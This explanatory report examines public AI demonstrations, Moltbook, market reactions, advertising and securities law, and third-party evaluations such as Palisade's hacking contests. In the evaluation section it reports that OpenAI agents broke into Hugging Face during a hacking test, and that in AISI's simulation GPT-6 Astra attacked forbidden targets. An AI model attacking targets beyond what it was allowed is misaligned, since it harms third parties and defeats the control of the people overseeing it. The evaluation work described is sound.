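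Meta bought Moltbook on 10 March for an undisclosed sum. The Next Web's *Meta has bought Moltbook, the AI agent ‘social network’* reported that Schlicht and his co-founder, Ben Parr, would join Meta's Superintelligence Labs. Meta praised their way of connecting agents through "an always-on directory". Meta's chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth, had said a few weeks earlier that he did not find Moltbook particularly interesting but was amused by the humans sneaking in.

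### Who wrote the posts?

Wiz concluded that Moltbook was "largely humans operating fleets of bots". Its figures show that Moltbook did not have 1.5 million separate participants, because anyone could register huge numbers of agents with a simple program, but they don't show who wrote the posts. An owner with 88 agents might have dictated every word or left all of them to run unattended.

Li tried to tell these cases apart by timing. An OpenClaw agent wakes on a schedule, typically every four hours or more, and decides whether to post. An owner who steps in can make it post at any moment. For each agent, Li calculated

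coefficient of variation = standard deviation of the gaps between posts / average gap

An agent that posts at gaps of 4, 5, 3 and 4 hours has a coefficient of variation of about 0.2. One with gaps of 6 minutes, 12 minutes, 12 hours and 4 hours has a coefficient above 1. Li applied the measure to 9,838 agents that had posted at least five times in two weeks.

| Coefficient of variation | Share of agents | Li's interpretation |
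|---|---|---|
| Below 0.3 | 5.9% | Autonomous |
| 0.3 to 0.5 | 9.4% | Autonomous |
| 0.5 to 1 | 29.9% | Unclear |
| 1 to 2 | 37.8% | Human-influenced |
| Above 2 | 16.9% | Human-influenced |

Li also traced six viral themes, such as the religion and the claims of consciousness, to the accounts that started them, and found that none clearly began with an autonomous agent. Four began with accounts that showed signs of human involvement, the site's design had encouraged the fifth, and the evidence on the sixth was mixed.

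Timing is an uncertain sign of human involvement. An agent that posted 20 times, exactly four hours apart except for one 44-hour outage, would have a coefficient of variation of about 1.5 if the outage counted as a gap. Li also searched the posts for other signs, such as advertising, and found no connection between these and irregular timing.

The shutdown provided a better check because owners had to reconnect their agents by hand. Of the agents that posted in the first six hours after the restart, 87.7% had irregular timing, compared with 36.9% overall. This suggests that agents with irregular timing had more attentive owners, but it does not show that those owners wrote the posts.

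Some critics, in turn, overstated how much humans directed the agents. Schneier on Security's *On Moltbook* (2026) quotes Cobus Greyling of Kore.ai, a company that builds agent systems for businesses, as saying that "nothing happens without explicit human direction". That is true of setting up an agent, but an OpenClaw agent could then post on its schedule without a new instruction each time. Li found that tens of thousands of agents had read and answered one another's posts, on a larger scale than in any previous experiment.

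The AI agents' conversations on Moltbook were shallow. *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (2026), which covers the first three and a half days, found that 93.5% of comments received no reply and more than a third of messages were exact copies of viral templates. *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (Garcia et al., 2026), which covers a much larger set of over four million posts, found more similarity to human forums. For example, a few agents and posts received most of the attention, and interest in a post faded over time much as it does among people. But according to the earlier paper, such patterns can arise in many kinds of network, so they are weak evidence that the agents formed a society.

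Astral Codex Ten's *Moltbook* suggests that asking whether what the agents wrote is true is more useful than asking whether they meant it. If an agent complains that its owner makes it work on a cryptocurrency site, one can ask whether it really does, although readers of a screenshot had no way to find out.

There seem to be no figures comparing how many people saw the claims with how many saw the corrections. Corrections began within a day of Karpathy's post, and large outlets soon repeated them. In March, TechCrunch described Moltbook in its headline on the sale as the network that "went viral because of fake posts". Anyone who followed the story for a week probably saw the corrections, but someone who saw only a shared screenshot may not have.

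Despite the doubts, the site listed almost 2.9 million registered agents by June. It said that people had verified only about 207,000 of them.

### How people generalise from examples

Researchers have run experiments on the narrower question of what people infer about an AI system from a single success or failure. In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Keyon Vafa, Ashesh Rambachan and Sendhil Mullainathan (2024) call this inference the human generalization function. It takes a person's prior belief and one observed answer, and gives their new belief about how the system will do on another question.

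Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan showed people a question and whether a respondent had answered it correctly, then asked how they expected the same respondent to do on a different question. The researchers collected about 19,000 judgements, covering 79 kinds of task from two standard benchmarks. The judgements were consistent enough for a language model to predict them. Participants generalised fairly well about other humans but much worse about AI, and they changed their minds about an AI more often after a wrong answer than after a right one.

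Watching a more capable model can mislead people more than watching a weaker one. When mistakes have serious consequences, people use a model only for questions they feel confident it can answer. GPT-4 could do worse than smaller models on the questions people would choose to give it, because its good answers to other questions had led people to trust it on ones it would get wrong.

In *Human Learning about AI* (2024), Bnaya Dreyfuss and Raphaël Raux tested one reason for such mistakes. They proposed that people judge a task's difficulty for AI by its difficulty for humans. An AI that solves a problem most people find hard then seems brilliant, and one that fails at something easy seems useless, even if neither result is good evidence of its overall performance. In their laboratory experiments, this habit distorted people's predictions and led some to make poor decisions about when to use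 AI.

The same habit appeared in a field experiment with an AI that gives parenting advice. Among equally unhelpful answers, those further from what a person would be expected to say reduced users' trust more and made users less likely to come back.

In several of the public tests, people seem to have judged the AI's general ability by how hard its task is for humans. Deep Blue and Watson seemed generally intelligent because chess and quiz shows are hard for people, while the agent at the Stockholm café looked hopeless at everything because it made simple ordering mistakes.

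The way an AI presents an answer also affects how confident people are in it. In *What large language models know and what people think they know*, Mark Steyvers and colleagues (2025) asked people to judge how likely a model's answers were to be correct. People overestimated the accuracy of answers that came with the model's usual explanations. Longer explanations made them more confident, even when the answers were no more accurate.

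These experiments use individual questions and short answers, with no famous people praising the system and no editor choosing the best clip. Selection makes a large difference to what a viewer should conclude. Suppose a viewer thinks there is a 20% chance that a new agent is reliable, meaning that it succeeds at a task 90% of the time. Otherwise it succeeds only 10% of the time. If the viewer sees one attempt, and it works, the chance that the agent is reliable becomes

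(0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1) ≈ 69%

Now suppose the company was willing to try up to 20 times and publish the first success. Even an unreliable agent would succeed at least once with probability 1 − 0.9^20, or about 88%. The chance that the agent is reliable is then

0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.88) ≈ 22%

The same video should move the viewer from 20% to 69% in the first case and hardly at all in the second.

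No published study appears to isolate the effect of a public AI spectacle on what people believe. Such a study would not be difficult or very expensive. It could show all participants a launch video and tell a random half of them the agent's failure rate. It would then ask both groups to predict the agent's success on new tasks, and ask again some months later.

### What surveys can show

Surveys track opinion over longer periods but rarely include questions about what caused a change. *From tools to thieves* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed survey of how people picture AI. It covers 12,933 Americans recruited through the online platform Prolific, about 1,000 a month for 12 months between May 2023 and August 2024. Participants completed the sentence "AI is like…" and explained their choice, which produced 11,790 usable metaphors. Common ones included a tool, a brain,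 a thief and a god.

Cheng and colleagues used language models to score each metaphor. For human-likeness, they measured how readily the word for AI could be replaced by a human pronoun:

score = log [(P(he) + P(she)) / P(it)]

where each P is the probability that a language model gives to that pronoun in the sentence. "AI is a teacher" scores above zero because "he is a teacher" is a more natural sentence than "it is a teacher". "AI is a library" would score below zero.

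Over the period, the metaphors' human-likeness rose by 34% and their warmth, meaning how friendly and well-meaning they made AI seem, rose by 41%. Cheng and colleagues did not report a similar rise in perceived competence, the trait an impressive demonstration would most obviously affect. People whose metaphors made AI seem warmer, more human-like or more competent tended to trust it more, but these measures accounted for only about a fifth of the differences in trust between people.

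Devin's launch in March 2024 fell within the survey period, but so did the release of many new chatbots, and millions of people used one for the first time in those months. Participants were not asked which events they had seen. The data are public, so one could compare answers from before and after the launch, but Anthropic also released its Claude 3 models that month. The sample matched the US population in age, sex, ethnicity and education, though people who do paid surveys online probably know more about technology than average.

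Polls from autumn 2026 show that the US public is worried about AI. In an AP-NORC poll published in October, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, 64% of US adults said AI was developing too fast and only 8% said too slowly. Our World in Data (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI*, compared five surveys and found more negative than positive views in each. In one of them, a Quinnipiac poll from September, 73% of respondents were somewhat or very concerned that AI could threaten human survival.

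None of these poll questions shows whether people overrate AI. Someone might say that AI is moving too fast because they believed an exaggerated launch video, or because they correctly noticed how much the systems have improved. To measure overrating, pollsters would have to ask people to estimate something that can be checked, such as the share of a set of tasks that a particular agent can complete.

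### Overrating a system and underrating the trend

Benjamin Todd (2026), in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of forecasts and found that most groups expected too little of AI. The public and superforecasters, people with a strong record of predicting events, were furthest below the actual results. AI experts did better but were still too low. Only the leaders of AI companies expected too much, and only slightly. Critics often say that AI spectacles make people expect too much, but if that were their main effect, forecasts should have been too high.

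Superforecasters had expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualized revenue by the end of 2026. By Todd's count, the two companies had reached $100 billion by July. Todd had been more bullish than most but still guessed too low on FrontierMath, predicting a best score of 32% by the end of 2026. Models reached 94% by September.

Some forecasters missed by less. Epoch AI reviewed a survey in which people had predicted benchmark results for 2025. The median forecast was almost exactly right for FrontierMath and for RE-Bench, a test of AI research skills. It was too low for OSWorld, a test of simple computer tasks (60% against an actual 72.6%), and furthest off for Cybench, a cybersecurity benchmark (62% against 82%). People who choose to answer detailed questions about benchmarks presumably follow AI closely, so they may have been better informed than the public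 in Todd's comparison.

Todd's result is strong evidence against the idea that people generally expected too much from AI in this period. Spectacles may still have had an effect, because people might have expected even less without them. Forecasts of revenue and benchmark scores also don't measure what people thought of any particular system.

A person can overrate one system and still underrate how fast AI is improving. Someone who believed Devin's launch videos in March 2024 overrated what it could do. If they also assumed that agents would improve slowly from there, they would have been wrong again by the end of 2025.

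Exposing a spectacle can lead people to overlook real progress. A reader who learned that Moltbook's most famous posts were fake might reasonably have stopped paying attention to AI agents just as they were becoming much more capable. Willison told the New York Times that the posts were "complete slop", but also that the site was evidence that agents had become significantly more powerful in the previous few months.

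## What investors, customers and regulators did with the claims

Share prices, funding rounds and fines are better recorded than beliefs because they have dates and amounts. Anyone can see what happened to them after a public claim about AI, but it is harder to show that the claim was the cause.

The best evidence that a claim influenced investors is a share price that moves within hours of a surprise, because little else has had time to change. Startups such as Cognition, Arena and Nof1 have no daily share price, so the best substitute is often an investor's stated reason. SUI Group, for example, cited Nof1's trading contests when it announced its investment, although investors want their decisions to look well founded. A funding round that follows an event, as Cognition's did after Devin's launch, is much weaker evidence. Investors negotiate for weeks or months, and a company about to raise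 money has good reason to stage a demonstration, so the planned funding may have led to the demonstration.

Claims that benchmark scores affect valuations often rest on weak evidence. In AI Engineer's *The Benchmarks Game* (2025), Darius Emrani, who runs the evaluation company Scorecard, argues that scores "control billions in market value". The only deal he cites is the software company Sonar's purchase of AutoCodeRover, a coding agent that had done well on SWE-bench. The score may have helped, but Emrani cites no statement from Sonar about its reasons, and Sonar presumably also wanted the product and its developers.

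Baack and colleagues' May 2026 study of model announcements treats companies' choice of benchmarks partly as a way of positioning products in the market. This is a reasonable interpretation of the companies' behaviour, but the study doesn't settle whether the scores raised valuations either, because it doesn't compare the announcements with prices or funding.

### Bard's telescope answer

The clearest market reaction to an AI demonstration came in February 2023, when Google was trying to catch up with ChatGPT. On 6 February it announced its own chatbot, Bard, and promoted it with a short animation on Twitter. In the animation, someone asks which discoveries by the James Webb Space Telescope they could tell a nine-year-old about. Bard says the telescope took the first pictures of a planet outside the solar system, but the Very Large Telescope in Chile had taken those in 2004.

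Reuters pointed out the mistake on Wednesday, just before Google livestreamed a presentation about its AI plans. Alphabet, Google's parent company, lost about $100 billion in market value that day, according to Coulter and Bensinger's *Alphabet shares dive after Google AI chatbot Bard flubs answer in ad*. The share price fell by as much as 9%, and investors traded nearly three times as many shares as usual. Alphabet's share price normally moves far less in a day, so something that day almost certainly caused the fall.

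Bard's mistake was only one possible reason for the fall in Alphabet's shares. Google's presentation gave no details of how or when Bard would become part of its main search engine. A day earlier, Microsoft had announced that it had already released a version of its search engine, Bing, with ChatGPT's technology built in, and Microsoft's shares rose about 3% on the Wednesday. Alphabet's shares had also gained 15% since the start of the year, so some holders could sell at a profit.

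The analyst Gil Luria told Coulter and Bensinger that Google had fallen behind in search and rushed its announcement, which led to the wrong answer. On this view, the mistake mattered as a sign of Google's wider difficulties. That is more plausible than the idea that one wrong fact about astronomy caused a $100 billion fall in market value by itself, especially as people already knew that ChatGPT made similar mistakes.

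Microsoft's demonstration contained errors too. Bing's summary of the clothing company Gap's latest results gave an adjusted operating margin of 5.9%, when the company had reported 3.9%, and presented Gap's forecast of falling sales as a forecast of growth. Dmitri Brereton, an independent researcher, found these mistakes, and *Google wasn't the only one to make errors in its A.I. demo* (Gordon, 2023) reported them about a week after the event. Microsoft's shares had therefore risen on a demonstration that was arguably less accurate than Google's, before most investors knew about the errors.

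The day's trading is strong evidence that investors lost confidence in Alphabet. But Bard's error and the disappointing presentation came too close together to tell how much confidence investors would have lost if Bard had answered correctly.

### Share prices after new models

Two Chinese models caused larger upheavals than Bard did. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (Taboga, 2026) compares share prices around the release of R1 in January 2025 with those around the release of Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 in July 2026.

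| | DeepSeek R1, 24–27 January 2025 | Kimi K3, 15–17 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| S&P 500 | −1.5% | −1.5% |
| Nasdaq 100 | −3.0% | −3.1% |
| Nvidia | −17.0% | −4.6% |
| MiniMax | Not available | −17.1% |
| Zhipu AI | Not available | −35.1% |

Both models scored close to the best American ones, but R1 was also much cheaper. DeepSeek charged $2.19 per million output tokens, compared with $60 for OpenAI's o1-preview. It reported a training cost of $5.6 million for R1's base model, excluding earlier research, while an outside estimate for GPT-4 was about $79 million. Investors reasoned that if such models needed so little computing power, AI companies might buy fewer of Nvidia's chips. Most of the efficiency figures came from DeepSeek itself, and Taboga notes that later analyses questioned them.

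Share prices moved mainly four to seven days after R1's release, once people had seen how many users it had and what outside analysts thought. The delay suggests that independent analysis may have affected investors more than the launch itself. Investors reacted immediately to Kimi K3, but it cost about as much as other leading models, and the worst losses fell on rival Chinese developers. Until then, Zhipu AI had made the highest-scoring open-weight model on a widely used index.

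Taboga does not attribute any of these falls to the models alone. Companies were reporting earnings in both periods, and in July 2026 chip shares were already falling and the war between the United States and Iran had escalated again. The differences between companies are more informative than the overall fall, because the war and falling chip shares don't obviously explain why Zhipu AI lost a third of its value while Alibaba, which also makes open-weight models, lost 0.7%. Alibaba has many other businesses to fall back on. But investors were responding to a new competitor with a product to sell, and its benchmark scores were only part of that news.

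Averaging over many releases reduces the influence of any one war or earnings report. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026) sorts companies by their exposure to AI, which it estimates from share prices over the previous 13 weeks. It then compares the most and least exposed companies around each release. After an adjustment for movements in the whole market, the most exposed companies did better by the following amounts:

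| Period | 29 releases by leading developers | 36 releases by others |
|---|---|---|
| Day before to day after | 1.09 points | 0.29 points |
| Release day and next day | 0.68 points | 0.19 points |
| Release day to five trading days later | 1.23 points | 0.71 points |

The larger gains around leading developers' releases are what one would expect if important models influenced investors. But the choice of dates can affect such results. The study dates DeepSeek R1 to 27 January 2025, when the American market reacted to it, instead of its release a week earlier. If researchers date an event by the market's reaction, the event will always seem to have caused one. Here the reaction was a fall in chip shares, so the choice of date probably didn't create the overall gain.

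Researchers can also check whether prices move just as much on ordinary days. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) compares changes in US government bond yields around AI releases with changes around placebo dates. If yields often moved as much on the placebo dates, the releases would poorly explain the changes. Even a good test measures the effect of a whole release, including the model's price, its availability and people's experience of using it. To isolate the effect of a launch video, researchers would need to compare similar models released with and without one.

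### Betting on first place

Some people bet directly on a public ranking. Polymarket, which also took bets on Alpha Arena, runs regular markets on which company will have the best AI model at the end of a month, and settles them by the highest score on Chatbot Arena. A share in a company pays $1 if that company wins and nothing otherwise, so a price of 30 cents means traders put the company's chance at roughly 30%.

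In these markets, "best" means the highest Arena score at a set time. The rules also have to specify which version of the ranking counts, because style control can change the order. The odds are a forecast of how visitors to one website will vote, so a reporter who quotes them as a forecast of who will win the AI race is misreading them.

These markets can produce useful forecasts, because traders who follow the industry closely profit from correcting wrong prices. People with inside information can profit too. Arena privately gives companies the scores of their unreleased models, so an employee could know before other traders that a new model was about to take the lead.

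A trader could also try to change the ranking by planting false votes. Suppose someone buys 50,000 shares at 30 cents each, and each share pays $1 if a particular company wins. If the false votes would raise that company's chance of winning from 30% to 50%, the expected payout would rise from $15,000 to $25,000, so the votes would be worth $10,000 to the trader.

The number of votes needed can be surprisingly small. Take a model that has won half of its 10,000 battles and is three points behind the leader. A lead of three points corresponds to winning 50.43% of votes, so the number of extra wins, k, has to satisfy

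(5,000 + k) / (10,000 + k) = 0.5043

which gives k ≈ 87. This assumes that all votes count equally and that the other ratings stay the same. If the model appeared in 2% of battles, the trader would have to open about 4,400 battles to meet it 87 times, and would have to recognise its answers. Arena's filters might catch such an unusual visitor, but someone who spread the work over many accounts would be harder to detect. The calculation shows why close races are tempting to manipulate, though it is no evidence that anyone has done it.

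### Figure's robots at BMW

Figure, a California startup founded by Brett Adcock in 2022, makes humanoid robots and is known for polished videos of them. In January 2024 it announced an agreement to bring its robots to BMW's car plant in Spartanburg, South Carolina. Adcock later claimed that its second model, Figure 02, could do 80% to 90% of manual human tasks, according to TIME. Its one task at BMW was to take metal parts from a container and place them on a fixture for another machine to weld.

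Public statements about the work repeatedly went further than BMW's account of it.

| Date | Figure's statement or video | Account from BMW |
|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | A "fleet of robots performing end-to-end operations" | One robot at a time, practising outside production hours |
| Late March 2025 | Video of a robot working in live production while a second stands idle | One robot doing one task |
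| June 2026 | Promotional video with four robots | One robot did the work and the other three took no part |

The first two comparisons come from Fortune (2025). Its reporter, Jason Del Rey, asked BMW what the "fleet" consisted of, and a spokesperson would not say whether the plant had only one robot or several taking turns. The third comes from *390亿美元，全球具身智能顶流Figure的三重泡沫* ("$39 billion: the triple bubble of Figure"; 周, 2026), which recounts a Forbes profile. It reports that the original trial had one robot working and another to take over during charging, and that Figure sent five to ten employees to help with the 2026 filming.

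Figure did not answer Fortune's questions before publication. Afterwards, Adcock called the article false and threatened to sue for defamation. But the article's main claim, that BMW was using one robot at a time, came from BMW, and Fortune had not denied that the partnership was real.

In November 2025 Figure reported that its robots had worked ten-hour weekday shifts, run for more than 1,250 hours, loaded over 90,000 parts and contributed to more than 30,000 cars. 周 reports that BMW confirmed the number of parts loaded and that the robots had helped build tens of thousands of cars.

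These figures show that the robot did real, sustained work, and they are much better evidence than a video. They also fit BMW's description of the scale of that work. The 1,250 hours amount to 125 ten-hour shifts, which one robot could complete in 25 working weeks. The robot loaded about three of the hundreds of parts in each car body, so "contributed to 30,000 cars" is accurate but sounds like a far larger share of the work.

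BMW was well placed to avoid being misled. According to Figure's press release, the agreement would proceed in stages with milestones, so BMW could watch the robot work before going further. Outside investors had less evidence. Weeks after the deal, Figure raised $675 million at a valuation of $2.6 billion. According to Sacra's *Figure AI*, it then raised over $1 billion in September 2025 at a valuation of $39 billion, 15 times the earlier valuation.

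The timing alone would be weak evidence that the BMW claims raised Figure's valuation. More directly, according to 周, a central argument for the higher valuation was the prospect of robot fleets that Figure had yet to deploy for BMW and another customer, the delivery company UPS. Investors were apparently paying for expected growth, and the BMW trial made that growth easier to believe in.

Fortune's report had no visible effect on Figure's valuation. Figure was already seeking $1.5 billion at a valuation of nearly $40 billion in February 2025, two months before the article, and it got almost the same valuation in September. Large companies such as Nvidia, Intel and Qualcomm took part, and they could have asked to inspect the robots. But Figure had set aside $1.2 billion of the round for two lesser-known firms, Parkway Venture Capital and Align Ventures. Neither had enough money of its own,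 so they pooled money from other investors, and Align accepted as little as $100,000. Someone investing so little can't usually send an engineer to South Carolina, so these investors probably relied more on videos and news reports.

By late 2026 Figure had shifted its focus to housework. In September it said that its robots, running its Helix 2.5 software, had completed 237 of 420 household tasks (56%) in 30 homes where it had not trained them. The margin of error is about five percentage points, or more if some homes were much harder than others. Figure deserves credit for publishing a result with so many failures.

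A video in November got more attention. Elon Musk, whose company Tesla is developing a rival robot, had said that most humanoid demonstrations were staged, and described a robot that could not find an apple after someone moved the table. Adcock replied with a 41-second clip of a Figure robot finding an apple after the table was moved. Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Leader spotlight* (2026) points out that no independent party has tested any of Figure's home demonstrations. The clip answers Musk's example, but the 420 trials are much more informative about what a customer could expect.

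Figure's former head of product safety, Robert Gruendel, sued the company in November 2025, alleging that it fired him after he warned that its robots could fracture a human skull. Figure says it dismissed him for poor performance, and no court has ruled on the claims. The company has continued to seek funding. According to 周, a board member said it was completing an extension of the 2025 round worth billions of dollars, though Figure would not confirm this.

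### 1X and the person behind the robot

The Norwegian-American company 1X was more open about how much human help its home robot, NEO, needed. It began taking orders in October 2025, at $20,000 or $499 a month. Joanna Stern of the Wall Street Journal tried NEO before the launch. It fetched a bottle of water from the fridge and took five minutes to put three items in a dishwasher. A 1X employee wearing a virtual-reality headset controlled it throughout.

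The test therefore gave information about NEO's hardware, but not about whether NEO could do these chores by itself. If a person needs five minutes to load three items using the robot's hands and cameras, better AI alone may not make the robot fast.

1X told buyers that NEO would do some chores itself, and that for others they could book a remote operator, who would see into their home through the robot's cameras. Customers could then decide whether they wanted that. But a viewer who saw only a clip of NEO at the dishwasher would probably assume that the robot was working alone.

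1X planned to deliver its first home robots in 2026. In December 2025 it announced a plan to supply up to 10,000 robots by 2030 to companies owned by the investment firm EQT, mainly for factories and warehouses. EQT's venture fund has invested in 1X, so the plan is weaker evidence of demand than an order from an unconnected customer, and the 10,000 figure is only a maximum.

### DoNotPay's robot lawyer

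Joshua Browder founded DoNotPay in 2015 to help people challenge parking tickets, and later advertised it as "the world's first robot lawyer". In January 2023 he announced that its AI would advise a defendant in traffic court the following month. The defendant would wear smart glasses that recorded the hearing, and the system would dictate replies through a small speaker. Browder also offered $1 million to any lawyer who would argue a case before the US Supreme Court by repeating the AI's responses.

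Neither event took place. Browder cancelled the traffic case later in January, saying that state bar officials had threatened him with prosecution and possibly jail. Most states prohibit practising law without a licence, and many courts restrict recording. Browder said DoNotPay would concentrate on consumer problems such as medical bills and unwanted subscriptions.

Drivers often win traffic cases because the police officer doesn't attend, so even one dismissed ticket would not have shown that the system's advice was good. In a useful test, lawyers would have graded advice on many cases without knowing whether it came from the AI or another lawyer.

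In September 2024, the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces US consumer protection law, alleged that DoNotPay had not tested whether its AI performed at the level of a human lawyer and had employed no lawyers to check the quality of its legal features. The complaint concerned the company's subscription service, which cost $36 every two months. DoNotPay had told customers they could sue for assault without a lawyer and quickly produce "perfectly valid legal documents."

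DoNotPay settled without admitting or denying the allegations, so no court examined the evidence. The FTC announced its final order in February 2025, with three main terms:

- DoNotPay had to pay $193,000.
- It had to notify people who subscribed between 2021 and 2023 about the limits of its legal features.
- It may not claim that its service performs like a real lawyer unless it has adequate evidence.

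DoNotPay's payment was small for a company that had promised to replace a $200 billion industry. The order's restriction on future claims may matter more, because breaking an FTC order can bring a penalty of more than $50,000 for each violation. DoNotPay can still sell its service and call it useful, but it has to test its AI before comparing it with a lawyer.

### What the law requires of a demonstration

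The same principle applies to other companies that advertise to American consumers. An advertisement is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a reasonable customer about something that matters to their decision, even if the company meant no harm. A company must also have a reasonable basis for a factual claim before making it. European Union law is similar and lets courts and authorities require companies to produce evidence for their factual claims.

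The US Supreme Court applied these rules to a staged demonstration in 1965. A television advertisement for Colgate-Palmolive's shaving cream appeared to show the cream softening sandpaper enough to shave, but the "sandpaper" was plexiglass covered in sand. The company argued that the cream could do this, given enough time. The court held that the advertisement was still deceptive because viewers thought they were seeing proof. By the same reasoning, a company that secretly used a remote operator in an advertisement for an autonomous robot could break the law even if the robot could do the task alone.

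In 2025 the FTC acted against Workado, which had advertised its detector of AI-written text as 98% accurate. The FTC alleged that the detector was designed for academic writing and that independent testing found it only 53% accurate on general text. Workado agreed to stop making accuracy claims without reliable evidence. The case suggests that a company takes a risk by advertising a score measured on one kind of material to customers who will use the product on another.

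Investors have separate protection under securities law, which also covers private startups that sell shares. The main American rule, Rule 10b-5, forbids false statements about important facts and half-truths that mislead by omission. Unlike consumer law, it requires proof that the speaker intended to deceive or was reckless. In 2024 the Supreme Court confirmed that silence alone does not violate the part of the rule that covers misleading statements. A startup whose system failed in nineteen of its twenty runs may therefore comply with that part if it shows investors only the successful run and says nothing about reliability, but not if it calls the system reliable while concealing the failures.

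Prosecutors have brought criminal cases over such demonstrations and claims. In 2018 the electric-truck maker Nikola published a video of a truck that seemed to be driving under its own power but was rolling down a hill. The video was part of the fraud case against Nikola's founder, Trevor Milton, whom a jury convicted in 2022 and President Trump pardoned in 2025. In April 2025 prosecutors charged Albert Saniger, founder of the shopping app Nate, with defrauding investors of more than $40 million. He had told them that AI completed customers' purchases, but according to the indictment the automation rate was effectively zero, and workers in the Philippines made the purchases by hand.

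## How public contests compare with independent third-party evaluation

American law requires a company to have a reasonable basis for its advertising claims, but the company can choose the test, run it and decide how to present the result. Third-party evaluators offer a check on this because, in principle, they don't build the systems they test or depend on the results. Their work is usually more careful than a public contest, although contests do some things better.

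### What a careful evaluation requires

The earlier cases suggest seven requirements. An evaluator should fix the question and the scoring rule before seeing any results. It should elicit the system's best performance, compare the score with a baseline, and repeat the test often enough to state the uncertainty. It also needs adequate access to the system, independence from the company that made it, and freedom to publish unfavorable results.

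The access an evaluator needs depends on the question. Chatbot Arena needs only a model's answers, because it measures which answers people prefer. Testing whether a model behaves dangerously inside the company building it requires far more access. In July 2026, during a test of their hacking skills, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Outside evaluators had often seen only the finished model, shortly before its release. The evaluation group Apollo Research argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that tests at that stage could not have caught this incident, because it happened much earlier in development.

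Government institutes sometimes come close to meeting all seven requirements. *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) describes a test that the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran before OpenAI released the model. AISI switched off the model's protective filters to see what it would attempt without them, and simulated every action so that nothing real could be harmed. It used two earlier OpenAI models as the baseline and published the unwelcome finding that the new model attacked forbidden targets more often than either.

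The table compares four of the public tests with these requirements.

| Requirement | Devin's launch | Chatbot Arena | Alpha Arena, Season 1 | Vending-Bench, first version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question fixed in advance | For the benchmark, not the videos | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Strong elicitation | Yes, by the maker | Left to the companies | Same instructions for every model | Same harness for every model |
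| Baseline | Earlier models without an agent's harness | Other models | None | One person, one attempt |
| Repeated runs and uncertainty | 570 benchmark tasks, but single examples in the videos | Thousands of votes, with intervals | One run of 17 days | Five runs per model |
| Adequate access | Full, but only for the maker | Yes, answers are enough | Yes, trades are enough | Yes, actions are enough |
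| Independence | None | Partial, since ranked companies are customers | Not a model maker, but plans to sell trading tools | Partial, since AI labs are customers |
| Bad results published | For the benchmark, with no count of attempts for the videos | Not for unreleased variants | Yes | Yes, including the worst runs |

Vending-Bench comes closest to a careful evaluation, though its developer, Andon Labs, is better known for its shop and café. Alpha Arena was open about its losses but ran only once. None of the four had a good human baseline, which is surprising because so much of the publicity was about whether AI could replace people.

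### Palisade's hacking contests

An open contest can produce an excellent human baseline. It can also improve elicitation, because many teams try to get the best out of the same models and a single team often fails to. In *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation*, Petrov and Volkov (2025) cite a hacking benchmark on which an earlier study had reported success rates of up to 40% for OpenAI's GPT-4o. Palisade Research, the non-profit where they work, raised this to 92% in five weeks by improving the harness.

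In March 2025 Palisade let AI teams enter two "capture the flag" competitions, run with the security-training company Hack The Box. Teams solve security puzzles and prove they have solved each one by finding a string of text hidden in it. Scoring is automatic, so an AI system can't win by sounding convincing.

| | AI vs. Humans | Cyber Apocalypse |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 48 hours | Six days |
| Puzzles | 20 | 62 |
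| Registered teams | 403 | 8,129 human teams |
| Teams that solved at least one puzzle | 158 | 3,994 |
| AI agents entered | 7 | 4 |
| Best AI agent | 19 solved, 20th place | 20 solved, 859th place |
| Position among all teams | Top 5% | About top 10% |
| Position among teams that solved anything | Top 13% | About top 21% |

The claim that the best AI beat about 90% of participants in the larger contest is therefore correct, but more than half of those teams never solved a puzzle, so the last row is a fairer comparison.

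Palisade set the difficulty of the smaller contest so that AI would solve about half of the 20 puzzles, but four of the seven agents solved 19. The outside teams' work explains only part of this result. Palisade also entered Claude Code, an ordinary coding agent, with instructions for this kind of contest, and it solved 19 too. Even the older Palisade agent used to set the difficulty solved 14, so the puzzles were probably easier for AI than Palisade had thought.

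Cyber Apocalypse is much better evidence for the value of outside teams. The best outside agent, CAI, solved 20 puzzles, while Palisade's three agents solved five, three and two. About two-thirds of the puzzles required an agent to work with an external machine, and Petrov and Volkov acknowledge that their harness wasn't designed for that. Palisade's results alone would have made AI look almost useless in this contest.

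Contests publicize the best result, which is what a government worried about hacking needs if it wants to know the most that anyone can get out of a model, but which misleads a customer who wants to know how a product usually performs. Solving 20 varied puzzles is also hard to do by luck, unlike finishing first after a few weeks of trading. Thousands of people attempted the same puzzles in the same period, which gave Palisade a human baseline that would have been very expensive to buy, while the prizes for AI teams came to $7,500.

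Even so, the result was only a minimum estimate of AI's hacking ability, because some of the strongest systems may not have taken part. Palisade invited nine startups that build AI for hacking and none accepted, although one it hadn't invited did take part. Petrov and Volkov guess that these companies didn't need the publicity or got it elsewhere, for example by ranking high in bug bounties.

### XBOW on HackerOne's leaderboard

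The startup XBOW became famous through one of these rankings. HackerOne runs bug-bounty programmes, in which companies pay outsiders to find security flaws in their software. In June 2025 XBOW announced that its AI system had reached first place on HackerOne's US leaderboard. It also announced $75 million in funding that month.

The leaderboard ranks participants by reputation points. They gain points for valid reports, with more for larger bounties, and lose points for invalid ones. XBOW said it had submitted almost 1,060 reports. By then, companies had fixed about 130 of the flaws and accepted about 300 more reports. Roughly 450 reports were duplicates, merely informative or not applicable, and most of the rest were awaiting a decision. XBOW said the system found the flaws automatically, but its staff reviewed the reports before sending them.

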